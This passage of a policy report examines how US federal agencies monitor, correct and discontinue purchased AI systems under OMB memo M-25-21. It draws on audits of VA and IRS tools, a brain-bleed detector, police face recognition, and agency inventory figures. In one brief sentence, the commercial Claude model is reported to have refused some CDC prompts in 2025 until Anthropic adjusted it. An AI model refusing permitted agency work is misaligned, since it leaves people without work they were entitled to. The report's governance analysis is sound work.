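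The health service agreed with the second and third recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the first, setting a target of April 2027 for all three. It promised guidance covering tests before deployment, impact assessments, ongoing monitoring and penalties for staff who misuse the tools. It did not commit to classing the chat tools as high-impact, although the promised checks would resemble several of the minimum practices. The penalties could work against the third recommendation, because clinicians who fear punishment may not report errors caused by a chat tool.

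Because of the January memorandum, the patient safety office had already gained a seat on the health service's AI assessment subcommittee and was planning to add an AI category to the next update of the reporting system. That category would help only with events that staff connect to AI. The promised work does not clearly include a label on AI-written notes, which the department would need to draw a sample or trace a fault.

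There is little public evidence of progress since June. According to Bureaucracy Times, the department's top AI official announced his departure in March and the under secretary who signed the reply resigned in July. The health service told the inspectors that Copilot Chat, which could not access the web during the review, now can, so clinicians are using a different product from the one the inspectors described. The department is also expanding its use of the scribe. Robles (2026), in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*, reported in September that the department wanted a department-wide contract for it this year.

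### The tax agency's collection chat

The information did not exist at Veterans Affairs, but the IRS had plenty of data on its chatbot for people who owe tax and hardly used it. The chatbot, introduced in December 2021, answers from preprogrammed topics and does not use generative AI. If it can't help, the taxpayer can move to a live chat with an employee. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audited both the chatbot and the live chat in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026).

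In March 2025 the auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot's menus, from the first prompt to the end, and found that 29 (14%) gave poor responses. Some led to a broken link, and one offered a tax form without explaining how to fill it in. The auditors then typed 53 terms into the search box, and the chatbot failed to recognize 44 (83%) or gave an insufficient answer. It did not recognize "Debit Card", a fairly basic term for a service that takes payments, and it sometimes replied with computer code. The Spanish version had no search box.

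None of this required access to the vendor's software. An IRS employee could have run the same test in a few days at any time in the previous three years.

The usage reports for the IRS's live chat system were wrong. They showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, though officials said the system allowed only three. A likely cause is that employees left finished chats open, and the software closed them only after four hours. The IRS asked the vendor to investigate in July 2025, and the two were still looking for the cause in December. In the meantime, the IRS limited employees to one chat at a time, but the reports still showed some handling up to 11.

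Other records were inconsistent too. For 2023 and 2024, the system held 635,684 codes for how a chat had ended but only 613,056 chats. Managers knew about the mismatch but had not investigated it. Based on those figures, 54% of chats ended without resolving the taxpayer's problem, including chats that people abandoned while waiting, though TIGTA warns that the true number is uncertain. The records also did not show why so many chats failed, because employees had nowhere to enter the reason. The vendor had set the system to report on only the last 18 months, so the auditors could not get data from before February 2023.

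The chatbot asked taxpayers whether its answers had helped, and thanked them with the words "We are collecting the information to help improve our service." But officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the replies. Taxpayers who used live chat had not received a survey since September 2022.

The IRS had no performance measures for either service, but it had credited chatbots with reducing phone calls and made live chat permanent in June 2025. It agreed to all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and said it had fixed the broken links and weak answers. The IRS could find faults without the vendor's help, but the search box in Spanish and a place for written feedback both needed a formal change request to the vendor.

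### Two faults that agencies found

Veterans Affairs has also done some of the best monitoring of a purchased system. Its National Teleradiology Program, whose radiologists read scans remotely, uses a commercial product that flags possible bleeding in the brain on head scans. The Food and Drug Administration had cleared the product for sale. *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) identifies it as version 1.0 of CINA, from Avicenna.ai.

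The program's staff compared the flags with the radiologists' own reports on 61,704 consecutive scans from January 2023 to February 2024. They published the results in *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024). The software returned an error on 3,383 scans. The rest came out as follows:

| | Radiologist reported a bleed | Radiologist reported no bleed |
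|---|---|---|
| **AI flagged the scan** | 1,192 | 4,464 |
| **AI did not flag the scan** | 384 | 52,281 |

The software missed about a quarter of the bleeds, and 79% of its flags were false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 91.7%, but software that never flagged anything would have scored 97.3%, because only 2.7% of the patients had a bleed. A vendor that quoted only accuracy would have told the department almost nothing about how well the software detected bleeds.

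False alarms also seemed to slow radiologists down. They took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds on a scan with a false alarm, and 8 minutes 38 seconds on one without a bleed or a flag. Some of that gap may have another cause, since scans with odd features that trigger false alarms probably take a person longer to read anyway. The researchers concluded that the tool's inefficiencies might outweigh its benefits in high-volume settings where bleeds are rare.

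The check worked because radiologists were reading every scan anyway, so the department already had an answer to compare with each flag. A random sample of 480 scans would have contained only about 13 bleeds, and the software would have missed about three of them, too few to measure how often it misses bleeds. However, the radiologists' reports were the standard, so the check counted the software's result as correct when both it and the radiologist missed a bleed.

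Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*, say that most customers for commercial medical AI can't measure performance or drift themselves and have to rely on the vendor. They built a prototype from off-the-shelf parts to monitor a brain-bleed detection tool continuously. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, tried using a language model for monitoring in a study of 332,809 scans from 37 American radiology practices. If such methods prove reliable, an agency could compare every flag with the radiologist's written report at little cost, and its staff would need to check only a sample of the comparisons.

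Essex Police, in England, found a fault in its live face recognition software through a field test. The software, made by the Israeli company Corsight, compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. Police can't tell from daily use how often such a system misses people, because they don't know which wanted people walked past unnoticed. So the force commissioned University of Cambridge researchers, who sent 188 actors past its working cameras.

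The system recognized about half of the actors on the watchlist. Wilding and Booth report that it was more likely to recognize men than women, and significantly more likely to recognize Black participants than others. False matches were very rare, but four of the six people it misidentified were Black, compared with about a quarter of the participants. If false matches were unrelated to race, there would be about a 4% chance that four or more of the six would be Black. The chance of three or more would be about 17%, so the evidence of a racial difference in false matches depends on a single person.

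The force stopped using the cameras and worked with Corsight on an update. It last used them in August 2025, before the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited it that November and before the Cambridge results came out in March 2026. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that all forces should routinely test for bias. A second study, by the National Physical Laboratory, found no statistically significant difference between groups. The force has since said it is confident it can start using the cameras again.

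This success came late. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that critics had attacked the force's equality assessment in May 2025 for relying on tests of other companies' software and repeating the vendor's claims of low bias. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says the cameras had scanned 2.5 million people before the pause. The force could have run the same test with actors before it began scanning the public.

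### Is a human reviewer enough?

Agencies often answer concerns about AI errors by saying that a person makes the final decision. After the January memorandum, a Veterans Affairs official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care. If reviewers reliably caught the AI's mistakes, an agency would have much less need to monitor it.

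Radiology is a hard test of this claim, because the reviewers are specialists who look at the original scan. The Veterans Affairs figures partly support it, since radiologists reported 384 bleeds that the software had not flagged. But Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a study at the University of Alabama at Birmingham in which radiologists became less accurate with a commercial tool for detecting brain bleeds. The study covered nearly 10,000 scans from 2021, so it is weak evidence about newer products, but it does show that people can do worse when working with a weaker tool than when working alone.

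Del Gaizo (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists about the same Veterans Affairs software. Only two said they trusted it when it disagreed with their first impression, which is some evidence against blind reliance. Four (6.2%) said they examined a scan less thoroughly if the software had not flagged it, and none of them specialized in brain imaging. About a third felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the software, which gives an unsure radiologist a reason to go along with it.

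The 6.2% figure is probably too low, because few doctors like to admit carelessness, even anonymously. The survey also measured opinions, not behaviour, and the software gave so many false alarms that radiologists had learned to distrust it. A tool that is right 99% of the time might well make people less careful, but this survey can't show whether it does. Cheuy, Na and colleagues describe a wider problem in radiology, where many AI tools run with little monitoring and clinicians have to work out for themselves which outputs to believe.

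Even good reviewers catch only a share of a tool's errors, so more errors get through when the tool gets worse. If a tool makes serious errors in 4% of summaries and caseworkers catch three-quarters of them, 1% of summaries still contain serious errors after review. If an update doubles the tool's error rate and caseworkers are as careful as before, that figure rises to 2%. The agency needs to know about the increase, but caseworkers may not notice and report it because each of them sees only a few dozen files a week.

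The main difference between these cases is whether the reviewer does the work independently. A radiologist who reads the whole scan can disagree with the software but saves little time. Only seven of the 65 said the software made them faster. A caseworker who reads only the AI's summary saves a lot of time but forms no independent view of the case. Clinicians who use a chat tool to draft a note are in between. They have seen the patient, so they may recognize an invented symptom, but they have to remember what the patient said to notice an omission.

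## Acting on what monitoring shows

When monitoring reveals a fault, an agency can respond in six main ways. The program office controls how its staff work, but only the contracting officer can enforce the contract, so some responses need both.

| Response | Who can order it | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the use | Program office | Works at once, without the vendor | The agency must know which cases go wrong |
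| Add human checks | Program office | Catches some errors before anyone knows the cause | Takes staff, and reviewers miss errors too |
| Require a fix | Contracting officer, using the program office's evidence | Keeps the service running | The vendor may refuse work outside the contract |
| Withhold payment | Contracting officer | Gives the vendor a reason to act | The vendor must have missed a standard in the contract |
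| Switch vendor | Contracting officer, with the program's budget | Ends reliance on a vendor that won't improve | Takes a new purchase, new tests and new training |
| Stop | Program office, its superiors, or the official who can withdraw the authorization to operate | Ends the harm from the tool | Someone still has to do the work |

Restricting how a tool is used is often the best first step. For example, the benefits agency's tool got worse after an update, mostly on files with handwritten notes. If reading a full file takes 20 minutes longer than reading the summary, stopping the tool for all 200,000 claims a year would require about 67,000 extra staff-hours, or roughly 38 full-time employees. Switching it off only for the 40,000 files with handwritten notes would require about eight employees and avoid some 8,000 of the 19,200 faulty summaries the agency could otherwise expect in a year.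 Accuracy on the remaining files would be almost what it was before the update.

Adding human checks is harder for an agency that bought AI because it was short of staff. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a person involved "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

A vendor may be able to change a product's settings, instructions or filters within days, but it usually can't repair a single fault inside a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a successful fix. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model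 usable for the agency's work. After any fix, an agency should test new cases as well as the ones it reported, because the vendor may have corrected only the reported ones.

Under the usual federal terms for commercial services, the government can have a vendor redo work that doesn't meet the contract, or pay less for it. These remedies are little help if the contract calls for "AI-assisted summaries" and gives no accuracy figure. If the agency bought through a reseller, withholding payment puts pressure on the reseller, which can't change the model.

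None of these responses corrects decisions the agency has already made. To reopen those decisions, officials need to know which cases the tool handled and which version handled each one. Veterans Affairs could not have identified these cases for its chat tools because it had no label for notes written with AI.

### The duty to discontinue

OMB's memo M-25-21 requires an agency to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" if a high-impact use does not comply with the seven minimum practices. The duty depends on whether the agency has followed the practices, not on the AI's error rate. An agency must stop using even an accurate tool if the agency has never done an impact assessment, but it may keep using one that is wrong in one case in ten if it has tested the tool, documented the risk and had an official accept that risk.

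In the memorandum's opening pages, OMB requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that "is not performing at an appropriate level" until it complies again, and to stop using it if they can't reduce the risk properly. OMB doesn't define an appropriate level, so an agency that hasn't set its own threshold can dispute whether each bad result requires action.

The duty covers only the AI part of a product. An agency could turn off the AI summaries in its case-management software and keep the rest, if the vendor has built in a way to do so. OMB doesn't explain what "safely" means either. A sudden shutdown can itself do harm. A hospital that relies on software to sort urgent scans, for example, needs another way to sort them before it turns the software off.

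OMB places the duty on the agency and does not name an official who must give the order. The chief AI officer can revoke a waiver at any time, but also grants waivers and promotes AI. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that Homeland Security's chief AI officer can waive the department's own AI rules without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, and that these waivers have no expiry date.

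Outsiders have few ways to enforce the duty. OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant harmed by a non-compliant tool probably can't sue under it. OMB can demand an agency's records, but an agency can avoid the duty by deciding that a use isn't high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management said that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

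### What agencies did by 3 April 2026

The best account of the deadline is FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which reporters contacted 28 agencies. Several reported ending or suspending uses:

- The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet federal standards, but its statement named none.
- Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses from deployed to pre-deployment or retired, and filled in the compliance fields for the 90 still deployed.
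- NASA said it had removed uses that did not meet the requirements.
- The State Department retired a high-impact pilot, although its spokesperson said it had decommissioned nothing.

Other agencies kept AI uses that did not yet appear to comply. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring protocols were still in development and the independent review was not complete. If the system was in operation without a waiver, NASA should have stopped using it. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements either.

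Some agencies reclassified AI systems as no longer high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Energy Department did it for two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. There can be good reasons for such a change, but an agency facing a deadline will also find it much easier than ending a service.

FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department waived the independent review of a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned, although it classed the tool as not high-impact and such tools don't need a waiver.

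The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security and Justice account for 169 of the government's 445 high-impact uses, so the public record doesn't show how the deadline affected a large share of them. No agency told FedScoop that it had stopped a named system because monitoring found it inaccurate.

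### Two systems that ended

The 2025 inventory does little to explain why agencies stop using AI, because its total for retired uses doesn't separate faulty systems from pilots that ended or contracts that ran out. Individual cases are more informative.

SoKAT, the suicide-risk software that Veterans Affairs dropped in January 2023, was fairly easy to stop because no crisis team relied on it yet. Officials also had a clear question about whether the software beat the existing tools by enough to justify the extra cost. An agency could ask the same question about any system before each contract renewal.

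Veterans Affairs did not write down what it had learned from the comparison. GAO calls this a missed opportunity because the department has several other AI purchases for suicide prevention, and their managers could have used the comparison to judge whether their own tools were worth the money.

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions. In March 2024 The Markup, a news outlet, reported that the chatbot was giving illegal advice, such as telling employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city added warnings and kept it online. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down, citing its cost.

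The reporters found the fault just by typing in questions and comparing the answers with the law, which the city could have done before launch. The city then had good evidence of wrong answers for almost two years and did not act on it. In both cases, officials cited cost when they ended the system. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that officials are more likely to act on a monitoring report if it gives the price of the service along with the error rate.

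### What makes stopping hard

Staff come to depend on a tool, and an agency may have cut jobs or raised its targets expecting to keep it. New employees may never have done the work without it.

The agency's own material may also be stuck in the vendor's system. This can include the original records, employees' corrections, saved prompts, settings and the history of which output belonged to which case. Even if the contract lets the agency export this material, it may get files that no other product can read. Officials should try an export early in the contract, while the vendor still hopes for a renewal.

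When an agency stops using an AI tool, it sometimes has no obvious process to return to. Employees can write their own emails without a chatbot, but without software that ranks thousands of tips, someone has to decide the order in which to read them, and the office may have dropped its old method years ago.

An agency using a system under a government-wide contract faces another difficulty because it does not manage the contract. It can tell its employees to stop using a model on GSA's USAi platform, but it can't negotiate a fix with the vendor. GSA can also withdraw a model that the agency wants to keep.

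### The order to remove Anthropic's products

In early 2026 GSA withdrew models in this way, for reasons that had little to do with how well they performed. The Defense Department wanted a contract allowing it to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase it out.

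The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later described what agencies did. GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi the same day, so agencies that got Claude through the platform lost it whether or not they were ready. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks. Claude was gone from the Treasury Department's systems within a week.

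Finding every place where an agency relied on Claude was a bigger job. On 2 March, three days after the order, Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". State Department staff were told to cancel their business with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. The Defense Department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and extended the ban to its contractors' work.

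Contractors also had to react. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on how to handle products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help.

The federal inventory would have been a poor guide to where agencies were using Claude. Government Executive counted 25 uses that named Claude, mostly at the State Department and Health and Human Services, but many entries leave the vendor blank, and Claude could be running inside another company's product. Government Executive also counted 102 uses of Microsoft's Copilot, so suddenly dropping Microsoft would probably be much harder.

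Replacing a model also means testing the new one. Before the Defense Department deploys a new Claude model, it and its cloud providers test security and compare the model's answers with earlier baselines and with people's responses. A rival's model would presumably need the same checks, which is one reason to allow months rather than days for a switch. The court described how quickly agencies cut access but not how their work suffered, so its account doesn't show whether any of them had a good fallback.

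On 26 March the California court blocked agencies from carrying out the order while the case continued, and on 3 April GSA began restoring Anthropic's products, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The government argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic not to tamper with its models, but on 27 August the judge found no evidence that Anthropic could access or alter a model once the Defense Department had deployed it. The judge also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Agencies may still drop Anthropic for lawful reasons.

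The Defense Department's own ban also rests on a second statute, and the government has so far won on that one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported the ruling in September. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) reports that the judges split two to one and that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear it. For now, civilian agencies can use Claude again, but the Pentagon's exclusion stands.

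### Planning an exit

OMB tells agencies that decide not to extend a contract to work with the vendor on carrying out its terms on rights and data. By then it is too late to add terms, so an agency needs an exit plan while the system is still working well. The plan should cover at least:

- every use of the vendor's model, including uses by subcontractors and inside other products
- who can order a stop, who acts when that person is away, and what result should trigger the order
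- how staff will do the work without the tool, and how many cases they can handle
- the records to export, in a format the agency has already opened with other software
- an alternative model that the agency has run on its own held-out test set
- how to find and recheck decisions that a faulty version influenced

The benefits agency could test its plan by having one office work without the summarizing tool for a day each quarter. Officials would learn how much longer each claim takes and whether newer caseworkers know how to read a full medical file. If claims took 80 minutes instead of 60, the agency could decide only three-quarters as many with the same staff, and a backlog would grow by more than 4,000 claims a month. Managers could then arrange overtime or temporary staff before they need to turn the tool off.

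## What agencies report about their monitoring

The public sees little of the monitoring that agencies do. Agencies report on it only in their compliance plans, which explain how they will follow M-25-21, and in their AI inventories, where they answer questions about safeguards.

### The 2025 compliance plans

The *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) from HUD, the federal housing department, states that every agency must post either a plan or a written determination that it does not use covered AI and does not expect to. The plans were due by 30 September 2025, six months before agencies had to have the seven minimum practices in place, so agencies could reasonably leave some things for later.

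For *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), FedScoop reporters found about 20 plans. For nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies, they found neither a plan nor the AI strategy that was also due. When asked, NASA and the Justice Department mentioned that autumn's government shutdown. The plans had changed only slightly since 2024, and no agency said it had granted a waiver.

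The table draws on the Department of Labor's *Compliance Plan* (2025), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), the Office of Personnel Management's *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), and the review procedure of the EEOC, which enforces the laws against job discrimination.

| Agency | Who checks | How often | What they check | Vendors' systems |
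|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | The chief AI officer's staff, or an outside auditor if those staff helped build the system | Offices report uses quarterly; monitoring of performance is "continuous" | Evidence that each use follows the minimum practices; performance and user feedback | New contract language in draft |
| Health and Human Services | The chief AI officer and the department's divisions, under a governance board | The board meets at least twice a year | Measures still to be developed | May ask vendors to update documents or run tests voluntarily |
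| Office of Personnel Management | A governance board chaired by the director | At least quarterly | Impact assessments, model cards, privacy documents and the inventory | No mention of what vendors must supply |
| EEOC | A governance board, with the owner of each use | "Regular reviews" | A summary of tests before approval; performance briefings | Product documents, case studies and customer references |

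Most of the intervals in the table are the time between meetings. A board that meets every quarter can review a system's accuracy only if someone has measured it since the last meeting, and Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management don't say who would measure it or how.

Labor comes closest to describing a working process. It says it has implemented monitoring that tracks performance and user feedback, and its chief AI officer's staff collect evidence that each use follows the practices. Bringing in an outside auditor when those staff helped build a system is also sensible, since they would otherwise be checking their own work. But Labor says in one part of the plan that offices are required to report their AI uses every quarter, and in another that a mandatory process for this "will be established", so the requirement was probably not yet binding. The plan also mentions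 continuous monitoring of a model's performance as part of the outside audit, so it is unclear whether a product bought from a vendor would be monitored the same way.

The plan from Health and Human Services consists mostly of promises to develop procedures for its inventory, a waiver process and measures for evaluating high-impact uses. The department also named its existing process for authorizations to operate as a way of ensuring ongoing compliance with the minimum practices, but that process covers only security.

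The same department said it might request that vendors "voluntarily take appropriate action", such as updating documents or testing, to bring systems into line before April 2026. This suggests that its contracts don't always give it the right to require these things. If a vendor refused, the department would stop using the tool until it complied, which is a firmer commitment than many agencies made. However, the commitment covers very little, because the department classes only two of its 447 uses as high-impact.

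The Office of Personnel Management describes its monitoring mostly in the present tense and gives the clearest account of how it would shut down a non-compliant system. Its board can suspend the authorization to operate, after which staff revoke access, archive the data and look for the root cause. But the board relies on documents, and the plan has no step for retesting a system after launch. The agency has given AI assistants to all its office staff, with monitoring "to ensure responsible use", which appears to mean monitoring the employees rather than the assistants.

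Its waiver process also has a gap that affects purchased systems. A program office that can't follow a practice may justify a waiver by citing technical or operational constraints, which could include a vendor's refusal to allow testing. OMB's own grounds for a waiver are narrower.

Other agencies describe their governance structures but say little about how they check a system in use. FedScoop reports that Homeland Security had written the risk management framework it promised in its 2024 plan, and that it re-evaluates waivers every year. It was also moving towards continuous authorization of its IT systems, which is a form of security monitoring. Veterans Affairs reported that it had found no use needing a waiver, and repeated nearly the same complaints about access to data as a year earlier. U.S. Medicine reports that the department lists ongoing monitoring for performance and adverse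 impacts among the safeguards for its medical scribe.

The Transportation Department has a more promising system. Its staff must use a central database that stores each high-impact determination, waiver and risk-reduction plan alongside the inventory. An official could look up what an office promised to do about a tool and ask whether the office had done it.

In *Who Governs Government AI*, Langevin (2026) blames some of the unevenness on M-25-21, which lets each agency decide how often and how thoroughly to reassess its systems. She warns that small agencies may struggle to build the same safeguards as large ones. Her example is the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., and was still developing its procedures. The problem predates the 2025 memorandum. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40%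 of the actions that earlier federal AI policies required of agencies.

### The inventory's monitoring question

In the 2025 inventory, OMB asked agencies nine questions about safeguards. The monitoring question, which is multiple choice, is whether there is "a process to conduct ongoing monitoring" for adverse impacts on the AI's performance and security, and on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

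AI Analytics sorted the answers on monitoring for the government's 445 high-impact uses of AI. It counted monitoring as established for 40, in progress for 87 and not stated for 318, and was right not to treat a blank as a "no". The 318 are about seven in ten uses, though AI Analytics mistakenly writes on its page that "roughly seven in ten agencies have said nothing at all".

Dividing 40 by 445 gives 9%, which is too low because OMB required answers only for fully deployed high-impact uses, and many of the 445 were not fully deployed. Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445 but had only 138 uses of any kind in operation, according to MeriTalk. About 94 of its high-impact uses were deployed before the April 2026 changes that FedScoop reported, so OMB required no answers for the other 121 or so. Two of the Energy Department's 29 high-impact uses seem to have been deployed.

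Subtracting 121 for Veterans Affairs and 27 for Energy leaves at most 297 uses that had to answer. If all 40 "established" answers came from deployed systems, they make up at least 13% of those uses. The true share is probably higher, because other departments also have high-impact uses that are still pilots or in development. Calculating the exact share would require matching each use's stage to its answer in OMB's file, because AI Analytics reports the stages only for the inventory as a whole.

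The blanks also say little about monitoring in particular. For all eight safeguards that AI Analytics counted, either 317 or 318 uses have no answer:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
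| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Feedback from users and the public | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

Agencies evidently either filled in the whole section for a use or left all of it empty. The "in progress" column is more worrying, because if a system is already deployed, an agency that is still setting up monitoring is running it without a safeguard that M-25-21 requires. Agencies also report established monitoring for 40 uses but finished impact assessments for only 37, so at least three uses have monitoring without a finished assessment. Staff may be monitoring those uses without a written record of the harms to look for.

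### What Brookings counted

Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses, which is the right base for the percentage, and found that more than 85% lacked some required information about how the agency was reducing risk.

Her method is strict in two ways. A use counts as incomplete if a single answer is missing, so a system with eight good answers and one blank is grouped with a system that has none. She also counted "in process" as missing when the use was already deployed. That is fair given the April deadline, but the 85% therefore includes systems whose agencies reported that they had not finished. The AI Analytics figures are consistent with her finding, since only 37 uses report a finished impact assessment and no more than 37 could therefore have a complete set of safeguards.

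Neither count shows that 85% of these systems go unmonitored, because an agency may leave the form blank for a tool it monitors carefully or fill it in when it does little monitoring. Wirtschafter published the study on 15 April, less than two weeks after the compliance deadline, when some agencies had only just updated their answers and others had not.

### Updates after the deadline

OMB told agencies to update their inventories to reflect compliance with the April deadline. Veterans Affairs did so for the 90 high-impact uses it still had deployed. The update improved on its original 2025 inventory, which the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler criticised in FedScoop for giving less detail about risk than the previous year's.

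These answers don't fit easily with the figure of 40. If Veterans Affairs had answered "yes" on monitoring for all 90 uses, the government-wide count of uses with established monitoring would be at least 90. AI Analytics rebuilt its register from OMB's file on 20 August and still found 40. Either the file predates the department's update, or most of the 90 answers fell short of "yes". An outdated file seems likelier, because the department told FedScoop it had complied. Anyone who wants the current position therefore has to read each agency's own inventory, and some of those are hard to use. GSA's, for example, does not sort its uses by risk.

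Homeland Security missed the April deadline and posted its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the safeguard answers for its high-impact uses, but some answers had disappeared:

- Customs and Border Protection decided that its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool was not high-impact after all. It gave no reason and erased the answers it had already provided.
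- ICE moved a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to the pilot stage. It deleted the safeguard answers, which had all read "in-progress".
- ICE listed a translation tool used in immigration interviews as deployed. The tool had been in operation since June 2025, but the earlier inventory had it as "pre-deployment".

The deletions don't prove that anyone stopped monitoring these tools, but the public can no longer see whether the department claims to monitor them. The department had listed the translation tool at the wrong stage, so it didn't have to answer questions about monitoring it, even though the tool was already in use. The Coast Guard had likewise used the pilot label for a system that spots people in distress in the water, although the system had been operational since September 2024. Agencies choose both the stage and the risk label, which determine whether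 they have to answer these questions.

### What a "yes" proves

A "yes" on monitoring shows only that an agency told OMB it had a process. OMB did not ask when staff last used the process, what they measured or what they found. It asked for a written account of each system's potential impacts but provided no space to describe the monitoring.

The question also covers several kinds of monitoring. An office that monitors only security might answer "yes" in good faith without ever having checked whether the outputs are right. The Health and Human Services plan shows how easily a department can treat security monitoring and checking outputs as the same thing.

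For a purchased system, a "yes" doesn't show what part the vendor plays in the monitoring. The process might be a test that the agency runs on its own cases, or a quarterly report from the vendor on its own product. The inventory also has a field for the data used to train or evaluate the model. An agency that describes its own test data there gives readers better evidence than a "yes" does.

OMB could learn much more by asking for the date, size and result of the latest test. For the benefits agency with the summarizing tool, an entry might read: "We tested the tool on 500 files in June. It summarized 452 correctly, down from 470 before the vendor's update." A reader would learn that the agency has a baseline, noticed a version change and measured its effect. Agencies might resist, because one that published a decline would look worse than one that had never tested. OMB therefore has good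 reason to require the same figures from every agency at once.

### Are the reports worth having?

Officials apply the inventory's labels differently, which weakens the main argument for it, that agencies can be compared because they all answer the same questions. Within Homeland Security, Brookings found, ICE labeled uses "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact" when their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label while noting that the output was not the sole basis. At the Justice Department, two offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Only one office called it high-impact, so only that office could be required to answer questions about monitoring it.

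Some entries are also too vague to judge. *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government* (2026), a Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the Justice Department described the output of one FBI tool only as "text". Readers can't tell from that description what an error would look like or whether the FBI would notice one.

The reports also let outsiders put pressure on agencies. FedScoop named Homeland Security among the agencies that had posted no update by the deadline, and the department posted one three months later. The timing doesn't prove that press attention caused the update. Reporters could see which answers the department had erased only because it had published them in January. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology praised the new entry for ICE's translation tool, which lists the vendor, the risks and the steps taken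 to reduce them.

Critics reply that the reports reward agencies for paperwork. Bowman's colleague Quinn Anex-Ries told FedScoop that this "shouldn't be a box-checking exercise just to make OMB happy". In a post about his review of the first year under M-25-21, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) described the result as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". The incentives support this view, because an agency that reclassifies a tool no longer has to answer the safeguard questions about it. An agency that keeps a tool's high-impact label and admits that its monitoring is unfinished also draws more criticism than one that quietly removes the label.

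These are good reasons to change the questions and to require a published explanation for every downgrade, but weaker reasons to abandon the reports. Without the inventory, nobody outside Homeland Security would know that its answers on the traveller identity tool had disappeared. Agencies would also still have to do the underlying work, because M-25-21 requires it.

The reports are probably most useful to inspectors general and other auditors, who can demand evidence for an agency's answers. An auditor could pick 20 uses for which agencies answered "yes" on monitoring and ask each program office for its last two sets of results. An office that monitors its system could send them the same day, but one with only a written policy would have none. Auditors should also sample the 110 uses that agencies presumed high-impact and then decided were not, because agencies did not have to answer the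 monitoring question for those.

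## What auditors find when they check

Inspectors general and GAO can demand an agency's test results, but their published audits of federal AI mostly check whether the agency has the required approvals, policies and records. Auditors have rarely measured how often a system is wrong.

### How an audit works

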